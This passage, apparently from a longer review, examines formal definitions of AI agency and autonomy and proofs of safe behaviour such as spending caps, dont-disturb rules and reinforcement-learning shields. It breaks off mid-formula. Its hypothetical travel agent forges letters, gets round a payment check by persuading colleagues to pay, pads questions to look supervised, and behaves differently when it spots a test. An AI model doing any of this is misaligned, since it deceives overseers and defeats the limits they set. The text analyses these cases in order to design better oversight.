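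The scientist could make the set large enough to include everywhere the grasshopper might go, but then it would no longer pick out the grasshopper. She could also replace the grid with a diagram with one variable for the grasshopper and another for the meadow. The blanket would then be easy to find, but only because she had already identified the grasshopper as a single object when she drew the diagram.

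John Wentworth replied that this reads "Markov blanket" too narrowly. The blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside and outside statistically independent, not just a fixed set of variables in the diagram. For example, it can be "the state of the cells around the grasshopper, wherever it is now". In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he admitted that the "wherever it is now" part is tricky and that he had no complete answer. Demski marked his post as no longer endorsed and referred readers to Wentworth's reply.

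Wentworth's reply shows that moving agents don't rule out blankets, but it leaves open how to find the right quantity. A formula about "the cells around the grasshopper" is usable only if we can identify the grasshopper after it has jumped. This is harder with AI agents. An AI travel agent may run on one server in the morning and another in the afternoon, start three copies of itself to compare hotels, and keep its notes in a file that other programs can edit. Infiltration has no definite value until someone decides whether the copies and the file are part of the agent.

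Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, praised Critch's post but had related doubts. He would rather describe boundaries as features of the world than as physical pieces of it. He also questioned the division into active and passive parts, because both the inside and the outside might control some part of a boundary, or neither might. Critch suggested calculating how much each side controls each feature and assigning the feature accordingly. Garrabrant thought forcing every feature into one category was too approximate.

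Philosophers have had a similar argument about the neuroscientist Karl Friston's use of Markov blankets. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* objects that people confuse a tool for statistical inference with a physical border between an agent and its environment. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that the statistical property gives living things neither a unique boundary nor a fixed one, but he welcomes this as a feature of minds that extend into their surroundings. A boundary that isn't unique or fixed is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide which files the travel agent may edit. She can choose a boundary that suits her purpose and defend it, as long as she doesn't claim that the mathematics determines it.

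### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy (a rule for choosing actions in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, since it would not grow to fit if the pipe were wider.

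Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

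Choosing left gives it only a 30% chance, so a hungry mouse that knows the odds goes right.

The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy for its choice, the slipperiness *p* for its position, and the placement *q* for whether it gets the cheese.

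An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds everything else constant and checks whether another mechanism responds. She moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1 and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. Going left now gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, so it changes its policy. She then puts *q* back to 0.9 and changes the ice so that *p* = 0.25, which makes the mouse usually end up on the side it didn't choose. It again learns to go left, so its policy responds to both mechanisms.

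Next, she tests whether the mouse cares about its position or only about the cheese. She hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adjusts its policy, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese doesn't affect anything else in the model, so she can't run the same test on it, and the mouse's response to changes in *q* still counts as evidence that it cares about the cheese.

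The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. She moves the mouse at random, regardless of its choice, and changes *q* again. Now a mouse that wants the cheese has no reason to change its policy. If the policy changed anyway, the cause would be something other than the consequences of the choice, and the choice would not count as a decision. The mouse passes this check, so the procedure labels its choice a decision and the cheese its utility, meaning what it is trying to get. In a model with more variables, the procedure would then group connected decisions and utilities into agents.

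Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct structure under five assumptions, two of which are very hard to satisfy with real systems. Agents must choose optimally under every change the experimenter makes, and she must be able to give each mechanism any form, with the agents able to learn about the change. The theorem doesn't cover agents that sometimes make mistakes, as current AI agents do, though the experiments may still be informative.

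Under this definition, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has ended, while the training process is. A safety test of only the finished program could therefore miss the source of its goal-directed behaviour.

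For a language model agent, the definition gives different answers depending on how the modeller describes the agent's behaviour. The underlying model may stop changing after training, but the agent can still read a notice that an airline has changed its rules and act accordingly. The modeller can describe the agent as adapting its policy, or as following a fixed policy that takes the notice as an input.

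Even so, a tester could use the idea without settling that question. Suppose an AI travel agent forges a letter of enrolment in a simulation. The tester can rerun the simulation with an airline that accepts such letters but charges students the full price, and make sure the agent knows this. If the agent stops forging letters, it was probably doing so to save money. If it continues, she should look for another explanation, such as a habit it picked up in training. She learns more this way than by counting forged letters, because the result suggests what else the agent might do to save money.

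The complete procedure would take far too many experiments for a complicated agent. With ten variables and their ten mechanisms, each taking only two values, testing every combination could require more than ten million set-ups, each run enough times to estimate probabilities. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods, but these usually rely on further assumptions.

The definition concerns agency, and one of its failures shows how much that differs from autonomy. If a human and a robot have exactly the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would therefore treat a company and an AI travel agent that perfectly shared its aims as one agent, whether the company approved every click or nobody had checked the program for a year.

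A definition of agency can still improve a safety analysis. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues had earlier considered a content recommendation system that might learn to push users towards extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, rather than for actual clicks. A causal diagram seemed to show that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually build such a model from records of how people responded to past recommendations, so the way recommendations change people's opinions can affect the predictions and, through them, the system's policy. The original diagram fitted both this case and a harmless one. *Discovering Agents* distinguishes the two by adding the mechanisms to the diagram, much as writing out the two spending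 filters distinguished the two travel agents, and this does not require a definition of autonomy.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test gives a yes or no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a scale. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, quantifies how much attributing goals helps us do so.

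To calculate it, one needs a prediction of how a system with a given goal would behave. Perfect behaviour would be the wrong prediction, because a system, like Shimi's average chess player, can pursue a goal without being very good at it. For each level of success that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, that policy chooses action *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to

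exp(β · *U*(*d*, *s*)),

where *U* is the expected utility of the action and β sets the level of competence. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability, compared with guessing at random, for whichever value of β predicts best.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best value of β makes the prediction match, so the score is

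0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as strong evidence that the result isn't an accident. A travel agent that always booked the most expensive flight would therefore score as high as one that always booked the cheapest.

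If the tester doesn't know what the goal might be, she can try many utility functions and take the highest score. She must decide which outcomes these functions can refer to. If they can refer to the system's own actions, the measure becomes useless, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

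They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes blows it one square upwards. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they replaced a growing share of a policy's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the measure was 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the program could find. With 50% random moves, these values fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% they were close to zero.

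In another experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness towards the real reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that a policy is aimed at the reward. The score does fall across the first three rows, but it rises slightly in the last. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal, as if only those squares were rewarded.

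In the first row, the search over many utility functions scored 34.3, while the real reward scored 37.8. The search should score at least as high as the real reward if it can represent that reward. The researchers explain that their program can get stuck before it finds the best function, so it gives only a lower bound. A low score might therefore mean either that an agent has no goal or that the search didn't find it.

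Small amounts of randomness also have a large effect on the score. An optimal policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8 for the real reward, while the policy with 10% random moves scores 2.4. This is probably because the model treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, while random moves are just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. A tester could therefore find very different scores for a steady agent and a slightly erratic one, even if both had the same goal.

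Suppose an agent can affect next year's outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow. By this measure, it must then be at least as goal-directed towards some function of tomorrow's state as towards next year's outcome. A tester looking for long-term plans therefore doesn't have to wait a year for evidence, but she does have to measure the right features of tomorrow's state.

Nobody could calculate the score over everything a language model agent might do, but a tester could calculate it for a few outcomes in a simulation. Suppose half the airlines give a discount for a letter of enrolment, and the agent can see which ones do. One version sends forged letters only to those airlines, and another sends them to every airline. If the only utility is getting the discount, both versions score ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Knowing the goal helps predict what they do only where a letter works, because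 sending a useless letter doesn't affect the utility. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could distinguish the two versions. If the airlines swapped policies and the agent learned of it, a version that was after the discount would send its letters to the other half, while the version that writes to every airline would still do so.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such experiments could help distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far. They also claim two advantages over the earlier test, which can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller has labelled some variables as mechanisms, and which needs some variables to represent utilities from the start.

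Their own measure is about agency rather than autonomy. An AI travel agent that single-mindedly pursues low fares can score high even if it asks permission for every payment. It can also score low because nobody thought to test for the right goal. If the agent buys and cancels forty tickets to learn how refunds work, a tester who measures only how strongly it pursues cheap trips may find no pattern in its behavior.

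## What a formal definition of autonomous agency must capture

Nobody can prove that one of these definitions is the correct one, just as Turing could not prove that his definition of computability was correct. People can still judge how well a definition serves its purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed tests for this in his work on "explication", the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one.

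### Carnap's tests

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, all of which are matters of degree. The new concept can still differ greatly from the old one. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday concept had included them, because the new classification was more useful. A concept is fruitful if it helps people state laws or connect their ideas to established theories. Simplicity only decides between concepts that do well on the other three criteria.

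Carnap's own work on confirmation shows the method in use. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable,

*P*(*H* | *E*) > some threshold,

or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before,

*P*(*H* | *E*) > *P*(*H*).

Suppose an odd purchase raises the probability that someone has stolen the company card from 1% to 20%. The purchase confirms the theft in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of raising its probability above a threshold of 50%. Mixing these two senses had led to an apparent proof that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap kept both definitions and used each for its own purpose. Researchers could likewise give autonomy two definitions, one for working unattended and one for generating goals.

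Carnap's view of formal definitions partly supports both sides of the dispute. He thought such definitions had often helped science, but he wanted people to clarify the old concept first through "informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). He also saw no need to replace an everyday concept that was already exact enough for the purpose at hand.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with a more precise one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so they disappear when someone states them precisely. That reply is weaker for autonomous agents, because the harm they can do doesn't disappear when someone defines autonomy precisely. A company could prove that its agent has little "autonomy" in some technical sense, and customers would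 take the word in its everyday sense and assume the agent was safe. The proof would protect them only if the technical sense were related to the harm the agent could cause.

### Cases that break a definition

Carnap's tests apply to any concept. One can find what a definition of autonomy in particular must capture by looking for cases where a plausible definition gives a useless answer.

A definition that measures autonomy by how rarely an agent needs outside approval must specify what counts as part of the agent. The company's travel agent sends every payment to a second program, which approves anything under £10,000. If the agent is only the booking program, it needs approval for every payment, but if it includes both programs, nobody outside it approves anything.

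A formal definition also has to specify from whom the agent is autonomous and about what, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's does. Otherwise it may give the same score to an agent that obeys only the manager and one that a thief has hijacked. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) characterises autonomy by the changing restrictions on what is up to an agent. On that view, too, asking whether an agent is autonomous makes sense only once the restrictions are named.

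The source of an agent's goals matters because it affects how people can stop it. Suppose two agents each buy and cancel forty tickets, leaving identical card statements. One does it because a manager asked for a report on refunds, the other because of a built-in drive to improve. The manager can stop the first agent by withdrawing her request, but someone has to change the second agent to stop it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still specify most AI systems' goals and leave only subgoals and plans to the system. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires this.

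Agents that work differently can also have identical records of past behaviour. Suppose two agents booked the same airline for every trip last year, and it was always the cheapest. One compares fares, while the other always books that airline. Their choices will differ only when another airline is cheaper, so a definition has to cover what an agent would do in circumstances that haven't yet occurred.

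A useful measure of autonomy would have to show both how much autonomy an agent has and for how long. A yes-or-no definition treats an agent that works alone for five minutes like one that works alone for a year. An average can also hide how long an agent works unsupervised. Suppose two agents each make 400 bookings over a year and ask permission for 200 of them. One asks before every other booking, while the other asks before each of the first 200 and never again. Both average one half, but the second agent makes its last 200 bookings without supervision.

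A definition applied to one program at a time would also miss the combined effects of delegation. The travel agent, like every other agent on the company's network, may spend up to £500 without approval. Asked to arrange a team outing, the travel agent has three others spend £400 each. None of them exceeds its limit, but together they spend £1,200 that no person approved.

A definition should also separate autonomy from capability. Suppose the company installs a better model without changing any permissions, and the share of bookings the agent completes without help rises from 60% to 95%. The agent has become more autonomous by that measure, but the company has given it no more freedom. Autonomy and capability can still affect each other. Chai and Railton describe how the game-playing program AlphaZero got better at chess and Go as its developers removed human input, since it could learn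 from its own games without their preconceptions.

Finally, a definition has to be hard to game. If the company measures autonomy by how often the agent consults a person, the agent can ask fifty questions about fonts and seat colours and then pay £560 for a trip without asking. It will look closely supervised, and the manager may get so tired of its questions that she stops reading them.

### How the definitions compare

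The table shows how well six of the proposed definitions meet these conditions. "Partly" means that a definition covers only some of the cases, or covers them only under extra assumptions.

| Definition | Where the agent ends | From whom, about what | Source of goals | Changed circumstances | Degree and duration | Groups and delegation | Separate from capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
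| Luck and d'Inverno | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Barber and Martin | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Ay and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

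Several of these entries are open to dispute. Luck and d'Inverno get a "yes" for the source of goals because that is what their definition is about. A critic could reduce it to "partly", since their formulas omit the requirement that a motivation not serve a further goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone get a "no" for capability because an agent that learns to manage without help becomes more autonomous by their definition. They could reasonably answer that this is what they mean by autonomy.

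Barber and Martin designed their measure for agents that decide together, but it gives each of four voting programs a low score even when no person has a vote. Kenton and colleagues' method can identify a single agent spread over several decisions, but it also counts a company and its travel agent as one agent if the two have identical aims. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether one wants to know what the pair will do or who is in charge. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness allows for incompetence, which is why it is rated "partly" for capability. In their experiment, though, a policy with 10% random moves scored far lower than the optimal one.

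The last two definitions are of agency or goal-directedness rather than autonomy, so it is not a fault that they barely cover whom an agent is autonomous from. Anyone who uses them to define autonomy has to add that part.

The table has no column for resistance to gaming because every entry would be "no". A company could lower Barber and Martin's score by adding voters, and lower the goal-directedness score by making its agent slightly erratic. An agent that recognised one of Kenton and colleagues' experiments could keep its policy fixed until the experiment was over. Fooling a test doesn't change whether a system meets the definition, but a definition that people can't apply to an uncooperative system isn't very useful for safety.

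Combining definitions would fill some of the gaps. The first column could draw on Critch's work on boundaries, the second on Castelfranchi and Falcone's relation, and the fourth on Kenton and colleagues' experiments. The result would be complicated, though Carnap would probably accept that. A more serious problem is that the definitions describe systems in different terms, such as sets of goals, probabilities and causal diagrams, so someone would have to show that all the descriptions fit the same machine.

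### Agency relative to an observer

A definition that could fill every column might still give different observers different answers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable for agency. They start from an earlier definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They claim that an observer must make a choice before checking each property, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

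For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of her surroundings, depending on how she uses it. For the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues' own statement that whether an agent is found in a causal model depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Goals are hard to use in a definition of agency because any behaviour fits some goal. If every outcome is worth zero, all actions are equally good, so whatever a system does is optimal. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer, as with Kenton and colleagues' test. An observer can describe an agent that responds to new information either as adapting or as following a fixed rule.

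Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically, and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a reference frame to later work. Even if they are right, a formal definition of autonomy is still possible, because it could include the reference frame. Speed also depends on a reference frame, yet physicists define it exactly, and the police can enforce speed limits because everyone measures speed relative to the road.

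The hard part is deciding who chooses the boundary around the agent. A company that wants a low autonomy score could count its payment-approving program as an outside supervisor. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the boundary to include every program the company controls, so that only a person's approval counts as outside supervision. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but some frames are clearly better than others for preventing harm.

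In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency is a measurable property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they treat it as something people attribute to others in particular social situations. They warn that a company may benefit from persuading the public that its models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the model. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the label. But regardless of who is blamed when a program sends a forged letter, an engineer still has to find out what made the program send it, and she can't learn that from people's attributions of agency.

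### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with a fixed frame and an exact definition, there may be no general way to check whether a program meets it. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

For example, suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it will ever order a payment of more than £500. For any program *P*, we could write a travel agent that runs *P*, orders a flight for £501 if *P* finishes, and does nothing else. This agent orders the payment exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. It follows from Turing's work that no procedure can do this, so the checker can't exist.

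The theorem limits automatic checking, but it doesn't prevent a property from being defined precisely. "The program orders a payment of more than £500" is clear, and the proof relies on that clarity. The theorem applies to narrow spending rules as much as to broad ideas about autonomy, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

The theorem applies only to a checker that handles every possible program and always answers, so engineers can get around it in several ways. A company can require programs to route every payment through a simple spending cap, and can reject any program its checker can't analyze. It can also test something narrower, such as whether the agent will overspend on one particular request within its first thousand steps, by running the agent in a simulation.

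The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a checker could in principle go through every state. In practice, there are too many states to check. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Some definitions of autonomy also fall outside Rice's theorem because they concern a program's design. Luck and d'Inverno's definition, for example, requires an agent to have motivations, and two programs could behave identically even if only one of them had motivations. Finding motivations in a trained network is still hard, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

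### Can anyone formalise natural agency?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue, more radically, in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no formal system can completely capture the agency of living things. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison has to respond to what matters for its survival, though nothing in its surroundings is labelled as relevant. Things matter to it because it must keep rebuilding itself or die. An algorithm works with symbols and rules that somebody defined beforehand, and its purposes come from outside. They conclude that only organisms are true agents.

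Part of their case builds on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who thought that a living thing produces everything that keeps it running. He expressed this in three equations:

*B* = *f*(*A*), *f* = Φ(*B*), Φ = *B*(*f*).

The metabolism *f* turns food *A* into products *B*. A repair process Φ uses those products to rebuild the metabolism, and the products act on the metabolism to rebuild the repair process. Rosen argued that no computable model could have this closed structure. Jaeger and colleagues compare his result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In their view, algorithms can approximate aspects of an organism but never capture everything it might do.

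The circle looks impossible because *B* has to be both a product and a function that makes other things. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) handles this with the lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which the same expression can be a function, an input or an output. In one solution, *B* is a function that takes anything and returns a machine that always outputs that thing, *f* is a machine that always outputs *B*, and Φ is a machine that always outputs *f*. Then *f*(*A*) is *B*, Φ(*B*) is *f*, and *B*(*f*) is a machine that always outputs *f*, which is Φ.

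These three functions show that a computer can handle the circularity, but they leave out most of what is interesting about organisms. Nobody would call them alive, since their "metabolism" makes the same product from any input. Mossio and colleagues claim only that a computer can simulate the closed structure. They concede that richer definitions of life might not be computable, and that a computer can't model an organism in Rosen's strictest sense, because no program builds the hardware that runs it.

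Researchers still disagree about Rosen. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as if time and materials made no difference to them. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends him and holds that closure is all or nothing, so gradually adding mechanical parts could not produce it. Some researchers who start from Rosen's ideas still pursue formal definitions. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, develop a model descended from his that includes time. They use it to distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that constrain it, from agency, in which it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings.

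Mossio and colleagues, writing fifteen years before Jaeger and colleagues, answer only the part of the later argument that comes from Rosen. Jaeger and colleagues also claim that nobody can list in advance everything an organism might come to do or want. If they are right about organisms, an AI travel agent would lack the kind of agency that resists formal description, because it is an algorithm, and their objection would not apply to it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) therefore recommends avoiding the term "AI agent". But the airline would still receive the forged letter, and a definition that helped to predict the forgery would be useful even if the program only imitated agency.

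Part of the objection does carry over to machines. The travel agent works in the same open-ended world as everyone else, where airlines go bankrupt and governments introduce new travel rules. A formal definition can specify how the agent would act in changed circumstances only if someone has a way to describe those circumstances, and some will be unexpected.

### Profiles instead of a single measure

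*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes each AI system by a profile with five dimensions instead of placing all systems on one scale. The dimensions are how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and how far it can act for reasons.

A profile avoids some pointless arguments about which system is more of an agent. A chess program plans far ahead but affects nothing beyond the board, while a script that pays invoices overnight moves real money without planning. Suppose the chess program scores 9 for planning and 1 for impact, the script scores 1 and 8, and they are equal on everything else. If the two dimensions count equally, the chess program is more of an agent, by 10 to 9. If impact counts double, the script is, by 17 to 11. With profiles, we can say one system has more agency than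 another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can describe how they differ without ranking them.

Chai and Railton propose a similar account with seven dimensions. The first six are abilities such as representing the environment, planning and learning. The seventh, autonomy, is the capacity to use those abilities without outside control. Their examples of agents that score low on these dimensions are a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Their account suggests scoring autonomy separately for each ability. The travel agent might plan trips alone but need the manager's help to decide whether to pay for them.

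Both accounts list autonomy as one dimension among several, so it still needs a definition, but the definition matters less. A company could require a person to approve payments by any system that scores high for direct impact, even one with almost no other agency. That rule would cover the overnight script that bought seven tickets, which a rule for "autonomous agents" might well have missed. Someone would still have to set the threshold for a high score, and neither account gives a formula for that.

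## Proofs of safe behaviour that leave autonomy undefined

Another advantage of a rule about payments over a rule about autonomous agents is that an engineer may be able to prove it works. Suppose every payment by the company's travel agent must pass through a small program that keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would take the total above £500. The agent can then never spend more than £500, however it works.

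### A spending limit for any agent

The proof is by induction: the limit holds at the start, and no single step can break it. Let *s*ₙ be the total after the agent's *n*th request to pay. Before the first request, *s*₀ = 0, which is within the limit. Now suppose that *s*ₙ ≤ 500 and the agent asks to pay an amount *p*. If *s*ₙ + *p* ≤ 500, the check allows the payment, and

*s*ₙ₊₁ = *s*ₙ + *p* ≤ 500.

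Otherwise the check blocks the payment, and *s*ₙ₊₁ = *s*ₙ ≤ 500. The limit holds in both cases, so it holds after every request.

This works for any value of *p*, however the agent chose it. The agent could be an overnight script, a language model, a being with its own life-plan or a program under a thief's control. At least for overspending on the card, this provides assurance without a definition of autonomy, so it counts against both stronger readings of "requires".

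The proof does depend on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Every payment must go through the check, so the agent can't have a second card or an account with a hotel. The agent must be unable to change the check or its total, and the total must survive a restart. The amounts must be final, because a hotel that gets approval for £200 and adds £60 at checkout makes the recorded total too low. The check must also handle requests one at a time. If the total is £300 and two requests for £200 arrive together, a check that compares both with £300 before recording either will approve both, and the total will reach £700.

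None of these assumptions mentions autonomy, but a more capable agent can make them harder to satisfy. A language model that can write and run code might find a way to edit the total, whereas a fixed script will never look for one. The company can move the check to the bank's computers, which doesn't require a definition of autonomy either.

The company can overspend even if the theorem is true. Suppose the agent pays £250 for a room, and the check then blocks a £310 flight because the trip would exceed its £500 limit. The agent emails a colleague in marketing and persuades him to put the flight on his own company card. The agent has spent only £250, so the theorem still holds, but the company has paid £560 for the trip.

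The engineer could extend the check to every company card. The agent might then ask the employee to pay for the flight herself and claim the money back. Each extension covers only one more way for money to leave the company. The engineer can write the proof without defining the agent, but she still has to choose the right property to prove.

### Conditions an agent must not disturb

Researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. It describes a hypothetical software agent that is told to reduce disk usage to below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

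Weld and Etzioni didn't define autonomy, or harm in general. They let people list conditions for an agent to protect, and they offered two levels of protection. The stricter one is *dont-disturb*. If *W*₀ is the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*ⱼ is the state after its *j*th action, then *dont-disturb*(*C*) requires that

if *C* holds in *W*₀, then *C* holds in *W*ⱼ, for every *j*.

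*C* might be "this file exists or has a backup on tape", with the rule applied to each file separately. The milder level, *restore*, requires only that the condition hold again once the agent has finished. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them has to compress them again afterwards.

The two levels also rank differently against orders. An agent ordered to free disk space must refuse if it can do so only by deleting protected files, because *dont-disturb* overrides its orders. But orders override *restore*, so the agent may leave a file uncompressed if its task requires that. The agent doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong when it received the order, so doing nothing satisfies every *dont-disturb* rule, and no two of these rules can conflict.

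Before the agent adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each rule. If deleting a file would break a rule, the agent can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. These checks are quick, but the search for a complete safe plan may take a long time or never finish.

The company could use such a rule to stop its travel agent from taking a colleague's seat on a full flight. Every existing booking would have to stay unless its owner had agreed to cancel it. But Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the starting state completely, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. Their model therefore cannot represent the colleague who reads an email and decides to pay for the flight. They acknowledged these limits, called the paper "a call to arms", and listed weakening these assumptions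 as the most important open question.

### Shields that look ahead

The spending check only has to consider one payment at a time, because blocking a payment leaves the total unchanged. Other dangers require planning, such as when a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield that plans ahead in this way for an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards.

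One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent tries to save energy by learning when to open the valve, while the shield ensures that the tank never overflows or runs dry. With no outflow, three seconds with the valve open can add 6 litres, so the shield doesn't let the agent open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though any overflow is still seconds away.

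Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a computer finds the safe states. It starts with the set of states that break the rule, adds every state from which the surroundings could force the agent into that set, and repeats this until no more can be added. The remaining states are the safe ones, and in each of them the agent has at least one action certain to lead to another safe state. An induction like the one for the spending limit then shows that the agent can stay safe forever.

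A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both designs enforce the rule and block an action only if it could lead to a violation in the shield's model of the world. They assume little about the learning program beyond the form of its inputs and outputs, so they don't need a theory of how the agent thinks.

Making an agent safe needn't slow its learning. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone and designed its shield on the assumption that a second drone was trying to hit the first. The shielded drone never crashed, even during training, and learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

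Sometimes no action is completely safe, so engineers limit the risk instead. Such a limit can fail in much the same way as a limit on single payments. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that makes four choices in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10%. The kind of shield they focus on permits a risky action if the agent could still keep the risk within 10% by being careful from then on. Each new calculation leaves out the risks the agent has already survived, so the shield permits the risky action all four times. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

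A shield's guarantee also holds only as far as its model is accurate. A shield can keep a drone out of any place marked as a building, but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. The model for the company card is very simple, because the running total has only 50,001 possible values, counting in pence from £0 to £500. A shield that stopped an agent from persuading colleagues to pay would need a model of how people respond to emails, and no existing theory of persuasion is exact enough for a proof.

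### Checking what an agent chooses

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, avoid having to model the world in such detail by proving something about an agent's decisions instead of their outcomes. They describe autonomous systems in one sentence of English, as systems that "decide for themselves what to do and when to do it". Their method applies to agents with explicit reasons for their choices, which programmers write as beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, tries all combinations of the information that the agent might receive. It checks that the agent never chooses something that it believes will end badly. In symbols, the requirement is

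B(φ ⇒ ◇*bad*) ⇒ □¬I φ,

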